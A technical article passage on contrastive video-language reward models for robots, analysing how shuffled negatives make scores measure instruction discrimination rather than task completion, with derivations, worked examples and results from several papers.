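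The results above are for the version of MineCLIP that accounts for frame order. The other version averages the frames, so a clip gets the same score played forwards or backwards. With that version, the success rate for milking a cow was only 6.5%, though it did better on zombies (72%) and portals (90%).

### Negatives from other moments of the same video

All of MineCLIP's training negatives come from other clips. The lead author of LOReL also led the work on R3M, an image encoder for robots that adds negatives from within the same clip. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained it on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people going about everyday activities. Part of the training uses a score $G$ that, like LOReL's classifier, takes a first image, a later image and an instruction. The loss for one clip is

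$$-\log\frac{e^{G(o_0,o_j,l)}}{e^{G(o_0,o_j,l)}+e^{G(o_0,o_i,l)}+\sum_{m=1}^{3}e^{G(o^{m}_0,o^{m}_j,l)}},$$

where $o_0$ is the clip's first frame and $o_j$ comes later than $o_i$. The instruction $l$ stays the same throughout, so this is only the column question. The middle term in the denominator is the negative from an earlier moment of the same clip, and the sum covers three other videos. For "open the drawer", the model has to score the open drawer above the half-open drawer and above the moving stapler.

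A frame showing a half-open drawer can also be the positive example, because training compares it with earlier frames. The loss therefore trains the model to order the frames of a successful clip, but not to recognize when the task is done.

To test how useful the encoder was for imitation, Nair and colleagues froze it and trained policies to copy demonstrations on 12 simulated tasks. Average success was 62.4% with the language loss and 53.2% without it, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the two kinds of language negative, because removing the loss removes both. The researchers left the use of $G$ as a reward to future work. A later survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), likewise presents R3M as a source of general-purpose visual features.

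LIV's InfoNCE loss pairs an instruction only with the last frame of its video, and the negatives are the last frames of other videos. A separate loss, VIP, handles time by comparing each frame with the last frame of the same video. It trains the similarity between the two frames to act as a value that increases as fewer steps remain. Since InfoNCE pulls the instruction towards the last frame, similarity to the instruction should also rise over the video. During the main training run on kitchen videos, the researchers also added a version of VIP that compares frames directly with the instruction.

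*LIV* compares training with and without VIP. It trains CLIP further on data from the test environments and uses the resulting model's scores to plan a simulated robot's actions.

| Further training of CLIP | Simulated kitchen | Simulated tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.2% |
| InfoNCE on last frames | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| InfoNCE on last frames, plus VIP | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Shuffled negatives alone helped a little, and adding VIP helped much more. The reward curves suggest why. After training with InfoNCE alone, the last frame and the instruction had nearly the same embedding, but the scores of intermediate frames rose and fell unevenly. A planner that compares half-finished attempts needs those scores to increase as the task progresses.

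*Video-Language Critic* puts the order into the loss more directly. The model sees an instruction together with frames from a whole episode and outputs one score, without computing a separate embedding for each. It trains on the symmetric InfoNCE loss plus a ranking term,

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\!\big(S(v^i_{1:t},l^i)-S(v^i_{1:t+1},l^i),\,0\big),$$

where $v_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$, $N$ is the number of matched pairs and $\alpha$ is the weight of the term. The model pays a penalty whenever seeing one more frame lowers the score. If the scores over four frames are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the only penalty is 0.1, for the drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

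The paper's ablation used 19 test scenes. Each scene has several videos that start from the same position, and the robot grasps at a different object in each video. Only one object is correct, and the model passes if it scores the successful video highest.

| Weight $\alpha$ of the ranking term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (InfoNCE only) | 80.0% |
| 3.3 | 82.1% |
| 10 | 83.2% |
| 33 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 85.3% |

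The ranking term probably helps, but the evidence is weak. The gain from 80.0% to 88.4% amounts to fewer than two of the 19 scenes, and the researchers chose the weight of 33 using the same scenes. They didn't try the ranking term without InfoNCE. The test also mainly checks whether the robot went for the right object, so a model could pass it without being able to distinguish a firm grasp from a failed one.

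In *DecisionNCE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for learning from human preferences that turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. They had no recorded preferences for their videos, so they assumed that a video suits its own instruction better than a mismatched video does. When all the mismatches in a batch serve as negatives, the formula becomes a version of InfoNCE. DecisionNCE has no negatives from the same video and no ranking term.

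DecisionNCE scores a segment of video by its first frame $o_a$ and last frame $o_b$. There are two versions, in which $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the image and text encoders:

$$\cos(\phi(o_b),\psi(l))-\cos(\phi(o_a),\psi(l))\qquad\text{and}\qquad\cos(\phi(o_b)-\phi(o_a),\,\psi(l)).$$

Swapping the two frames reverses the sign of either score. If the drawer going from shut to open scores 0.5 for "open the drawer", the same frames in reverse must score −0.5. LOReL needed swapped images as extra negatives to learn this, whereas DecisionNCE has it built in. This causes the same problem with "move the stapler" as LOReL's swapped pairs did, because sliding the stapler left and sliding it back can't both get a positive score.

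Li and colleagues trained DecisionNCE on videos of people in kitchens and then used its scores to plan for a robot in a simulated kitchen. None of the models they compared had trained on data from that simulation, and all had low success rates. The first version of DecisionNCE succeeded 10.1% of the time and the second 12.2%, compared with 5.4% for LIV, 3.6% for R3M and 1.6% for CLIP. Li and colleagues also tested instruction discrimination by comparing the scores of matched and mismatched pairs, which DecisionNCE separated more clearly than the other models did.

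### Which moments count as a match

If training clips can come from anywhere in an episode, some show an unfinished task, and InfoNCE treats those clips as full matches with their instructions.

| Model | Negatives from other videos | Other moments of the same video | Frames matched with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | Other clips in the batch | Not used | A clip around a random moment of the narration |
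| R3M | Three other videos | Earlier frames as negatives | The first frame and any later one |
| LIV | Last frames of other videos | Separate loss (VIP) | The last frame only, in the InfoNCE term |
| DecisionNCE | Other segments in the batch | Not used | Any two frames in order |
| Video-Language Critic | Other episodes in the batch, and failed ones | Ranking term | Frames from across the whole episode |

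The problem is most serious for DecisionNCE and MineCLIP. DecisionNCE picks a random start frame and then a random later end frame. If a drawer begins to move three quarters of the way through a video, about 40% of the segments end before it moves, but they all count as matches for "open the drawer". Because the negatives all come from other videos, the model can match these segments to the instruction by detecting an arm moving toward a drawer.

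Li and colleagues argue that the model still learns about time from the sampling, since late frames are more likely than early ones to end a segment. In a four-frame video, the last frame ends a segment between five and six times as often as the second. This favours finished tasks on average, but the loss does not require a finished task to score higher than an unfinished one.

MineCLIP pairs each clip with what the player is saying at the time. A player might talk about shearing a sheep while walking towards it, while shearing it or after putting the wool away, and all three clips would count as matches.

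R3M also matches unfinished moments with the instruction, but it requires later frames to score higher. Video-Language Critic avoids the problem in its InfoNCE term by taking 12 frames from across the whole episode, and its ranking term covers the unfinished stretches. LIV's InfoNCE term never includes unfinished moments from successful demonstrations, so it doesn't train the model to reward or reject them.

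### Adding failed episodes to the batch

Video-Language Critic is the only one of these models designed to train on failed attempts. *Video-Language Critic* points out that a model can solve part of the matching task by connecting objects in the caption with objects in the scene. Failures in similar scenes should make this shortcut less useful.

The researchers add failed episodes to the batch without captions. In the worked batch, a video of a gripper slipping would become a fourth row with no matching column. It would be a negative example against the video of the drawer opening for "open the drawer", and a much less useful negative for the other two instructions. The more useful comparison requires a batch with both a failure and a success at the same task. The ranking term excludes failures because there is no reason for the score to rise during a failed attempt.

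To get failures, the researchers took the programs that generate demonstrations for 50 simulated robot tasks and replaced each action with a random one 70% of the time. This gave them 1,600 failures to go with 2,000 successes. This method takes little effort, but a robot that acts at random most of the time probably fails in cruder ways than a policy that has nearly learned the task.

The ablation compares two ways of using the failures, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, because every version of the model trained on them in some form. Treating failures only as negatives gave 80.0% accuracy on the 19 scenes, against 76.8% when they weren't limited to that role. In an alternative design with separate embeddings for video and text, using them only as negatives did worse, at 60.0% against 72.6%. With so few scenes, neither result is conclusive.

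For policy training, the reward combined the model's score with a bonus for real success, weighted 50 times as heavily. The researchers checked each policy at the point in training where a policy trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward solves the task.

| Reward model's training data | Tasks tested | With the model's score | Success bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 simulated tasks | 25 | 78% | 58% |
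| 40 of the simulated tasks | 6 not in training | 72% | 41% |
| 698,000 real-robot episodes | 25 | 63% | 58% |

The gains in the first two rows are substantial. The gain in the last row could be due to chance, since each average has an uncertainty of about 4 points. As with MineCLIP, the bonus meant that the score only had to guide the policy towards success, and a false-positive reward could do only limited damage.

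A smaller planning experiment removed the bonus and compared attempts at the same task. For each of 12 test cases built from tasks outside the training set, the model scored one successful attempt and five in which the robot aimed at random positions. It ranked the successful attempt first 80% of the time, against 36% for LOReL and about 17% for guessing. This is a form of rollout ranking with a fixed instruction. Because the same objects are in every attempt, object matching alone could not explain a result this far above chance. However, an arm that aims at a random position is far easier to reject than one that reaches the handle and loses its grip.

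## What the trained score measures: instruction discrimination or task completion

An attempt detector and an outcome detector agree on most of the pairs that shuffling produces, so examining individual pairs doesn't show which of the two a model will become. It helps instead to consider the score that would minimise the training loss with unlimited data and a model that could represent any function. That score has an exact formula for both binary classifiers and InfoNCE. The formula has no term for completion, so finishing the task changes the score only if it changes which instruction an episode tends to be paired with in the dataset.

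### The best possible classifier

Let $p(\tau,l)$ be the probability of drawing episode $\tau$ with instruction $l$ at random from a dataset of matched pairs, and let $p(\tau)$ and $p(l)$ be the marginal probabilities. A shuffled negative combines the episode from one random draw with the instruction from another, so its probability is $p(\tau)\,p(l)$.

When positives and negatives are equally common, a single pair contributes

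$$-\,p(\tau,l)\log R\;-\;p(\tau)\,p(l)\log(1-R)$$

to the loss, where $R$ is the model's output for that pair. A fully flexible model can choose each output separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives $p(\tau,l)/R = p(\tau)\,p(l)/(1-R)$, and therefore

$$R^*(\tau,l)=\frac{p(\tau,l)}{p(\tau,l)+p(\tau)\,p(l)}.$$

The log-odds of this output are

$$\log\frac{R^*}{1-R^*}=\log\frac{p(\tau,l)}{p(\tau)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid\tau)}{p(l)}.$$

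This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the episode and the instruction, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. It is positive if seeing the episode makes the instruction more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it leaves the probability unchanged.

Physicists train classifiers on shuffled pairs because they want this ratio. Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022), in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*, give the example of a planet's mass and the light curve of the star it orbits. A simulator generates matching pairs of masses and light curves, a classifier learns to distinguish them from shuffled pairs, and its log-odds show how much a light curve raises the probability of a particular mass. *Calibrating Bayesian Tension Statistics using Neural Ratio Estimation*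 (2024) derives the same result for balanced batches.

When a video replaces the light curve and an instruction replaces the mass, the classifier estimates how strongly the video indicates its instruction, which is almost by definition instruction discrimination.

On the example desk, every full recording of a drawer opening has the instruction "open the drawer", which appears in a quarter of the data. The best output for this pair is $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, and its log-odds are $\log 4$, or 1.39. The output stays below 1 because one shuffled negative in four repeats the episode's own instruction. Nair and colleagues discard such repeats, which changes the best odds on the desk from $4p$ to $3p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is $p(l\mid\tau)$. Both rise with $p$ and depend on nothing else, so they rank videos in the same order.

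Under this formula, scores for different instructions also aren't comparable, because each instruction has its own maximum score, $-\log p(l)$. The maximum is 1.39 for an instruction that makes up a quarter of the data and 4.61 for one that makes up a hundredth, so a score of 1.3 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Scores also depend on the ratio of negatives to positives. With nine negatives per positive, the log-odds of every pair fall by $\log 9$, or 2.2, and even a completed drawer opening gets an output of 0.31.

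### The same target under InfoNCE

InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who also derived its best possible score. Take the column question from the worked batch, where the instruction $l$ stays fixed and the model has to find its video among $N$ candidates. The true partner comes from $p(\tau\mid l)$, the distribution of videos with that instruction, and the others come from $p(\tau)$. If video $i$ is the true partner, the probability of getting this particular batch is

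$$p(\tau_i\mid l)\prod_{j\neq i}p(\tau_j).$$

Dividing by the product of all the $p(\tau_j)$, which is the same whichever video is the partner, leaves $p(\tau_i\mid l)/p(\tau_i)$. The best guess for the probability that video $i$ is the partner is therefore

$$P(i)=\frac{p(\tau_i\mid l)/p(\tau_i)}{\sum_{j}p(\tau_j\mid l)/p(\tau_j)}.$$

For the softmax to give this answer in every batch, the similarity $S$ divided by the temperature $T$ has to equal the logarithm of that ratio, plus some number that is the same for all videos. By Bayes' rule, $p(\tau\mid l)/p(\tau)$ equals $p(l\mid\tau)/p(l)$, so the result is pointwise mutual information again:

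$$\frac{S(\tau,l)}{T}=\log\frac{p(l\mid\tau)}{p(l)}+c(l).$$

The batch size doesn't appear in it. More candidates may speed up learning, but the target stays where it was.

The row question, which fixes the video and asks for its instruction, leads to the same formula with $c(\tau)$ in place of $c(l)$. Leaving $c(\tau)$ undetermined is much worse than leaving $c(l)$ undetermined. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) proved the general result that two scoring functions give identical softmax probabilities exactly when their difference depends only on the item that stays fixed. If a model is trained only on the row question, all the scores of one video can therefore shift by any constant without changing these probabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that nothing limits the size of this shift.

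In the slipped-gripper example from the previous section, the video's similarities with "open the drawer", "close the drawer" and "move the stapler" were 0.55, 0.5 and 0.2, and a softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gave "open the drawer" a probability of 0.61. Adding 0.2 to each similarity leaves that probability and the row loss unchanged. But it raises the failed attempt's similarity with "open the drawer" to 0.75, above the 0.6 of the video in which the drawer opens. Recognizing completion requires comparing episodes under one instruction, and a softmax over instructions cannot determine that comparison.

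The column question does fix it, because both videos compete for the same instruction. Most of the models in the previous section train on rows and columns together. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that the best similarity is then pointwise mutual information plus a single constant for the whole dataset. The row question allows an extra term that varies only with the video, and the column question allows one that varies only with the instruction, so training on both leaves only a constant. MineCLIP's reward avoids the problem differently, because anything added to all of a clip's scores cancels out in its softmax over prompts.

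But the column question compares only videos that appear in the data. Ma and Collins assume that every possible input has some probability of occurring. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves its version for "almost every" input under the distribution that supplies the negatives, which excludes inputs that never occur. If no recording shows a gripper slipping off a handle, then $p(\tau\mid l)$ and $p(\tau)$ are both zero for a video of that event, their ratio is undefined, and the model can give the video any score and still minimize the loss.

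Ryu and colleagues also show how to remove the leftover constant. They add a further option to the multiple-choice question, that none of the candidates is the true partner, and Miller and colleagues add a similar one. A score of zero then always means that the video and the instruction go together no more often than by chance. That would make it easier to set a threshold for paying out a reward, but it wouldn't widen the gap between a finished attempt and an unfinished one. (In Ryu and colleagues' own experiments on learning general-purpose features, the extra option didn't improve results.)

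The choice between the two losses therefore matters less than it might seem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a paper on why different models come to represent the world in similar ways, shows that both lead to pointwise mutual information. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) relates this approach to logistic regression, a simple binary classifier.

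### What an unfinished attempt earns

Consider two videos from the desk. One shows the drawer being pulled fully open. In the other, the gripper has closed on the handle but the drawer is still shut. Suppose that 95% of videos like the first carry the instruction "open the drawer", as do 90% of videos like the second, perhaps because the arm rarely grips a handle for any other reason. The instruction makes up a quarter of the data, so the scores are

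$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.25}=1.34\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{0.90}{0.25}=1.28.$$

The unfinished attempt, which stops with a hand on the handle, gets 96% of the reward for opening the drawer. Both scores are correct, because videos with a hand on the handle are 3.6 times as common among the "open the drawer" videos as in the dataset overall, and videos of an open drawer are 3.8 times as common.

A video of an arm at rest contains no information about the instruction, so its score is zero. If the reward is the change in score at each step, the robot has collected 1.28 of the available 1.34 by the time it grips the handle, and pulling the drawer open adds 0.05.

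Other ways of turning the score into a reward don't fix the problem. The classifier's outputs for the two videos are 0.79 and 0.78. Bahdanau and colleagues give a reward of 1 for any output above one half, so both videos would get the full reward. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the output, which gives rewards of −0.23 and −0.25. Discarding repeated instructions, as Nair and colleagues do, spreads out the upper end of the scale, and the log-odds become 4.04 and 3.30. The unfinished attempt then gets 82% of the finished attempt's reward, which is better, but the classifier's outputs are still close, at 0.98 and 0.96.

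Percentages also mean little for InfoNCE, whose scores can shift by a constant. What survives every shift is the gap between two videos under one instruction:

$$\log\frac{p(l\mid\text{finished})}{p(l\mid\text{unfinished})}.$$

Here the scores of the finished and unfinished videos differ by $\log(0.95/0.90)$, or about 0.05. If the batch contained only these two videos, the optimal InfoNCE probabilities would be 51% for the finished one and 49% for the unfinished one. A planner that uses only the order of the scores would still choose correctly if the model were perfect, but an estimation error of a few hundredths is enough to reverse the order.

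### Three kinds of data

The 90% in this example is an assumption about the dataset, and everything else depends on it. Three ways of collecting and cutting up the data lead to very different values.

| What the dataset contains | Share of hand-on-handle videos labeled "open the drawer" | Their score | Score of a finished opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole successful episodes | No such videos | Undefined | 1.34 |
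| Clips from any moment of successful episodes | 90% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Episodes that people described afterwards | 10% | −0.92 | 1.34 |

**Whole successful episodes.** If every recording ends in success and the model always sees the whole recording, its training never includes a gripper that closes on the handle but fails to move the drawer. The model has to extrapolate to score such a video. Two models with the same training loss can give it completely different scores, depending on their design, their pretraining and the order in which they learned things. The score will probably be fairly high, because a slipped grasp looks more like a drawer opening than like a stapler sliding across a desk. But this is a guess about how neural networks generalise, and it can't be confirmed from the formula.

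The exception is the handle-touching episode, which ends like a failed opening but is never labeled with the instruction "open the drawer". The data do determine a score for that kind of ending, and it is very low.

MineCLIP and DecisionNCE train on clips taken from any moment in an episode. Every drawer-opening episode contains a moment when the gripper is on the handle, and a clip that ends there counts as a match for "open the drawer". The training data therefore determine that an unfinished attempt gets a high score. Collecting more of the same data would only bring the model's score closer to 1.28.

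The same thing happens if a dataset includes failed attempts but counts each one as a match for the instruction the operator was trying to follow. Training on these pairs raises the scores that failures receive.

Such a model's scores can still look like a measure of progress. In a successful episode, the score starts near zero, rises as the arm moves toward the drawer, and levels off once the video makes the instruction obvious. On a plot, this curve is hard to distinguish from that of a model that tracks how far the drawer has moved. The difference appears only if the robot stops after the score levels off but before the task is done.

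Suppose instead that people watch each recording and write down what the robot did, as they did for Nair and colleagues. If the drawer stayed shut, most would write something like "grab the drawer handle", but a few would guess what the robot was trying to do and write "open the drawer". If 10% do so, the score for a hand on the handle is $\log(0.10/0.25)$, or −0.92, which is 2.25 below the score for a finished opening. The classifier's output drops to 0.29, below the threshold of one half. In the two-video batch, InfoNCE would assign 90% to the finished opening and 10% to the hand on the handle.

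Shuffling can now produce real near misses. When the program pairs the recording of the shut drawer with "open the drawer", it creates a near miss with the label 0, and no one had to stage a failure or mark one. Failed attempts that the annotator described as something else fill the empty cell in the table of right and wrong instructions.

Mismatched pairs can therefore teach a model to recognize completion, provided that annotators labeled episodes by their outcomes and that the data include incomplete attempts. If annotators describe intentions, or write "open the drawer" for a drawer that moved half an inch, even the best possible score will rate incomplete attempts as complete. Filtering can also undo the benefit, because it tends to remove recordings that nobody could describe as an accomplishment first.

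### How close a trained model comes

The formula describes a perfect model with unlimited data, and a real model might not match it. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may settle on a suboptimal solution and that a similarity between two vectors may be unable to express the right values. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) raises a stronger objection, which is that pointwise mutual information is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, whereas cosine similarity can't go below −1. The paper concludes that models of this kind don't really learn pointwise mutual information and don't need to.

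This objection probably matters little for rewards. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 widens the range to [−10, 10], and −10 works as well as minus infinity for a stapler instruction paired with a drawer video. The values that separate a finished drawer opening from an unfinished one lie well inside this range.

A binary classifier can learn the wrong odds between labels, even with unlimited data, if the model has too few parameters to get every score right. In an example from Ma and Collins with two inputs and two labels, the true odds of one label against the other are 1 to 3. The binary loss converges to 3 to 7, while the softmax loss recovers the true odds. But when they trained neural networks to predict the next word of a text, the binary loss gave better predictions than the plain softmax loss in nearly every comparison. They take this to mean that the networks were flexible enough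 to avoid the problem, and a modern video model has far more capacity than those networks.

A shortage of informative negatives is the more serious obstacle. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on speech recordings and then tested how well its features identified the speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The ideal score would use the speech sounds in both cases. Presumably the model could reject most of the mixed-speaker negatives by voice alone, so it learned less about the speech sounds.

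The same shortfall in robotics probably explains why LOReL had trouble with drawers when it was trained without swapped images. People had described its episodes afterwards, so in principle it could have learned what an open drawer looks like from shuffled negatives alone, but few of the descriptions were of a hand merely reaching a drawer.

### Asking for the instruction or asking about completion

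A large vision-language model, which takes in video and text and predicts further text, can produce both kinds of score without any reward training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, tried both. In their main version, the prompt contains the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability that its next word is "True":

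$$r_t=\log p_\theta(\text{True}\mid\tau_{1:t},\,l),$$

where $\tau_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$ and $\theta$ is the model's weights.

In the other version, described in an appendix, the prompt breaks off just before the instruction. The score is the log-probability that the model would continue with that instruction, added up over its tokens (words or parts of words) $l_1, l_2, \dots$:

$$r_t=\sum_i\log p_\theta(l_i\mid\tau_{1:t},\,l_1,\dots,l_{i-1}).$$

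This is the model's estimate of $\log p(l\mid\tau)$. Pointwise mutual information also subtracts $\log p(l)$, but that term is the same for every video under a given instruction, so omitting it doesn't change how attempts rank. The appendix version is therefore closely related to the score that shuffled negatives produce.

Chen and colleagues found it less effective than asking about completion, though they give no figures. They hypothesize that the model assigns a high probability to the name of any object that has appeared in the video. If the instruction is to peel an apple and an apple is on the table, the word "apple" would be likely whether or not anyone has peeled it.

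They didn't test this explanation, and it is incomplete. An apple that is in view from the first frame to the last raises every frame's score by about the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the frames. The order would get worse only if the part of the score that depends on the rest of the instruction responded weakly or erratically to what the robot does, so that small changes in how well the model can see the apple outweighed it. The hypothesis more readily explains why the score would be high when the robot hasn't touched the apple. The comparison to reward models trained on mismatches is also only an analogy, because the vision-language model learned its probabilities from other material.

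*Reward-Zero* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its method has a vision-language model describe an image and then compares the description with the goal. When the goal was a command, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", models repeated its language in their descriptions even when the task was 0% complete, which inflated the similarity. The researchers rewrote the goal as a description of the end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A sentence like this has a low $p(l\mid\tau)$ when $\tau$ shows only a hand on the handle, because few people would write it about a shut drawer.

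*TOPReward* also tests the two abilities separately, and the results suggest that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. For instruction discrimination, Chen and colleagues scored 20 videos against 20 instructions, rescaled the scores so that every row and column summed to 1, and averaged the scores for matching pairs. Guessing gives 0.05. For completion recognition, they used 150 successful and 129 failed attempts and measured how often a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% by guessing. The completion scores combine the rise in the model's confidence over the video with its answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. The comparison model, Robometer-4B, had been trained as a reward model on robot data.

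| Model | Instruction discrimination | Completion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.420 | 93.9% |
| TOPReward, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.376 | 96.5% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.149 | 93.0% |

Robometer-4B was far worse than the smaller TOPReward model at matching videos with instructions, but about as good at telling successes from failures. The larger TOPReward model did slightly worse than the smaller one on instructions and slightly better on completion. Some of the gap on instructions may come from the scale of the scores, since a model that spreads its scores more widely gets a higher figure. Robometer-4B also used separate outputs for the two tests. Even so, the instruction results would have been a poor guide to the completion results.

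A model asked directly about completion can still judge it poorly. Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes, so the method relied slightly on success labels. *ProgressCompass* (2026) reports a small test in which TOPReward's progress estimates were off by 50 points out of 100 on videos that stopped early, compared with 32 on videos paired with an unrelated instruction. TOPReward normally rescales each video's scores so that the highest counts as complete, which would explain some of the error on shortened videos if the test used that rescaling.

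## Why a randomly chosen instruction is usually too easy to reject

Robot datasets usually cover many places. Suppose the drawer video was filmed at a desk in one laboratory, and the program picks the instruction "put the kettle on the stove" from a video of another laboratory's kitchen. No kettle is in view, so a model can reject this pair from the first frame without tracking the arm's movement. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it separates the positives from the negatives in training but isn't what the designers wanted the model to learn.

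### How much the first frame reveals

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) measures how well the scene alone identifies the task on two simulated benchmarks. The researchers trained a classifier to name the task from the first frame of an episode, and a robot policy that received no instructions. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks, the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. In the simpler of two settings, the policy succeeded 78.5% of the time without instructions and 75.8% with them. On LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share a scene, the classifier was right 8.6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Removing the instructions there cut the policy's success from 95.8% to 9.2%.

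RoboTwin may be an extreme case, since the classifier only had to choose from a fixed list of tasks it had trained on. But *LangForce* (2026) describes the same pattern in goal-driven robot datasets generally, where the scene leaves almost no uncertainty about the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that each demonstration supplies many different frames but only one instruction, which encourages a policy to rely on the images and ignore the instruction.

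A reward model trained on shuffled negatives has to use the instruction, but it can usually reject a mismatch just by checking whether the instruction suits the scene.

### A thousand scenes, worked through

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 scenes with ten tasks each and one successful episode of every task, for 10,000 episodes in all. Suppose also that each instruction names objects found only in its own scene, so it fits no other. If one episode is the anchor, the item whose true partner the model has to find, then nine of the other 9,999 episodes share its scene. A random negative therefore comes from the same scene with probability 9/9,999, or about once in 1,100 draws.

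An InfoNCE batch of 256 contains 255 episodes besides the anchor. Each of the nine other episodes from the anchor's scene is absent from the batch with probability $1-255/9{,}999=0.9745$, and all nine are absent with probability of about $0.9745^9=0.79$. So for about 79% of anchors, every wrong instruction in the batch comes from a different scene.

Suppose a scorer uses only the scene, giving one high score to every instruction that suits the scene and a very low score to the rest. If $k$ of the wrong instructions come from the anchor's scene, the softmax splits the probability evenly among $k+1$ candidates, and the loss is $\log(k+1)$.

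| Same-scene negatives in the batch | Share of anchors | Loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18.7% | 0.69 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.10 | 0.021 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 1.39 or more | 0.002 |
| **Average** | | | **0.15** |

Guessing among 256 candidates gives a loss of $\log 256$, or 5.55 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). Recognising the scene alone therefore cuts the loss by 97%, to 0.15. Recognising the action perfectly could remove the rest, but even that wouldn't require recognising a finished task, because the same-scene negatives are successes too.

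A binary classifier has even less to gain from checking anything beyond the scene. With one shuffled negative for each matched pair, it can label 99.95% of the pairs correctly by checking the scene alone. Its average penalties on matched and shuffled pairs then add up to 0.007, compared with 1.39 for a model that always outputs one half. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier would seem to have nothing left to learn, even though it ignores the rest of the instruction.

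The scene-only loss depends on the assumption about instructions. In real data, "open the drawer" suits any room with a drawer. If one random instruction in a hundred suited the anchor's scene, the scene-only loss would be about 1.15 instead of 0.15. The model could then reduce its loss further by using the action, but the scene would still account for about four fifths of the possible improvement.

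### Why training stalls

Let $s$ be the log-odds that a classifier assigns to a negative pair. The loss on that pair is $\log(1+e^{s})$, and its slope is the sigmoid

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The slope determines how much the pair changes the model's weights. At the start of training, with $s=0$, it is 0.5. It falls to 0.007 once the model rejects the pair with a score of −5, and to 0.00005 at −10. InfoNCE behaves the same way, because its slope with respect to each wrong candidate's score equals that candidate's softmax probability.

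A same-scene negative still produces a large gradient when the model scores it as highly as a matched pair. At a score of 5, the slope of the loss is 0.993, about 150 times the slope for a negative at −5. But with 128 matched pairs and 128 shuffled negatives per batch, only about one classifier batch in nine contains a same-scene negative. In the other eight, the model can fit every pair without using the action.

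So training slows greatly but doesn't stop. The model could still learn to read actions from the rare same-scene negatives, given enough data and time. But if there are only 10,000 episodes, a large model may instead memorise the few such pairs it keeps getting wrong.

Research on image models supports this. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) shows mathematically that a model can ignore some features of its input and still have a near-optimal InfoNCE loss, at a point where training is likely to get stuck. According to *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), the choice of positive and negative pairs critically affects which features the model learns, and minimising InfoNCE isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts.

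*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) measured how much easy negatives help a model learn to pick out an image from a pool of others. The model needed the hardest 5% of negatives but not the rest. These image models weren't given instructions, so the figures don't carry over directly to robots. But in the worked example, only 0.09% of the negatives share a scene with the anchor, far less than 5%.

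### What larger batches add

A larger batch gives each anchor more chances to meet an instruction from its own scene.

| Batch size | Anchors with no same-scene negative | Scene-only loss | Loss from guessing | Share of the loss removed by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 79% | 0.15 | 5.55 | 97% |
| 1,024 | 38% | 0.54 | 6.93 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 1% | 1.49 | 8.32 | 82% |
| All 10,000 episodes | 0% | 2.30 | 9.21 | 75% |

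Adding more random negatives helps, but it is an inefficient way to get hard ones, because only one comparison in 1,100 is between episodes from the same scene, whatever the batch size. In a batch of just ten episodes from a single scene, the scene-only scorer would do no better than chance, which is why many later methods choose their negatives instead of adding more random ones.

Batch size also limits what can be concluded from a low loss. Mutual information is the average of the pointwise mutual information over all matched pairs, so it measures how much an episode reveals about its instruction. In the example it is $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats, of which the scene accounts for $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.91, and the choice of task within the scene accounts for $\log 10$, or 2.30.

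Researchers often estimate mutual information from an InfoNCE model as

$$\hat I=\log N-\mathcal{L},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The loss can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't exceed $\log N$. As *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains, the estimate is therefore too low whenever the true value is larger than $\log N$, and researchers have responded with large batches or a stored pool of old negatives.

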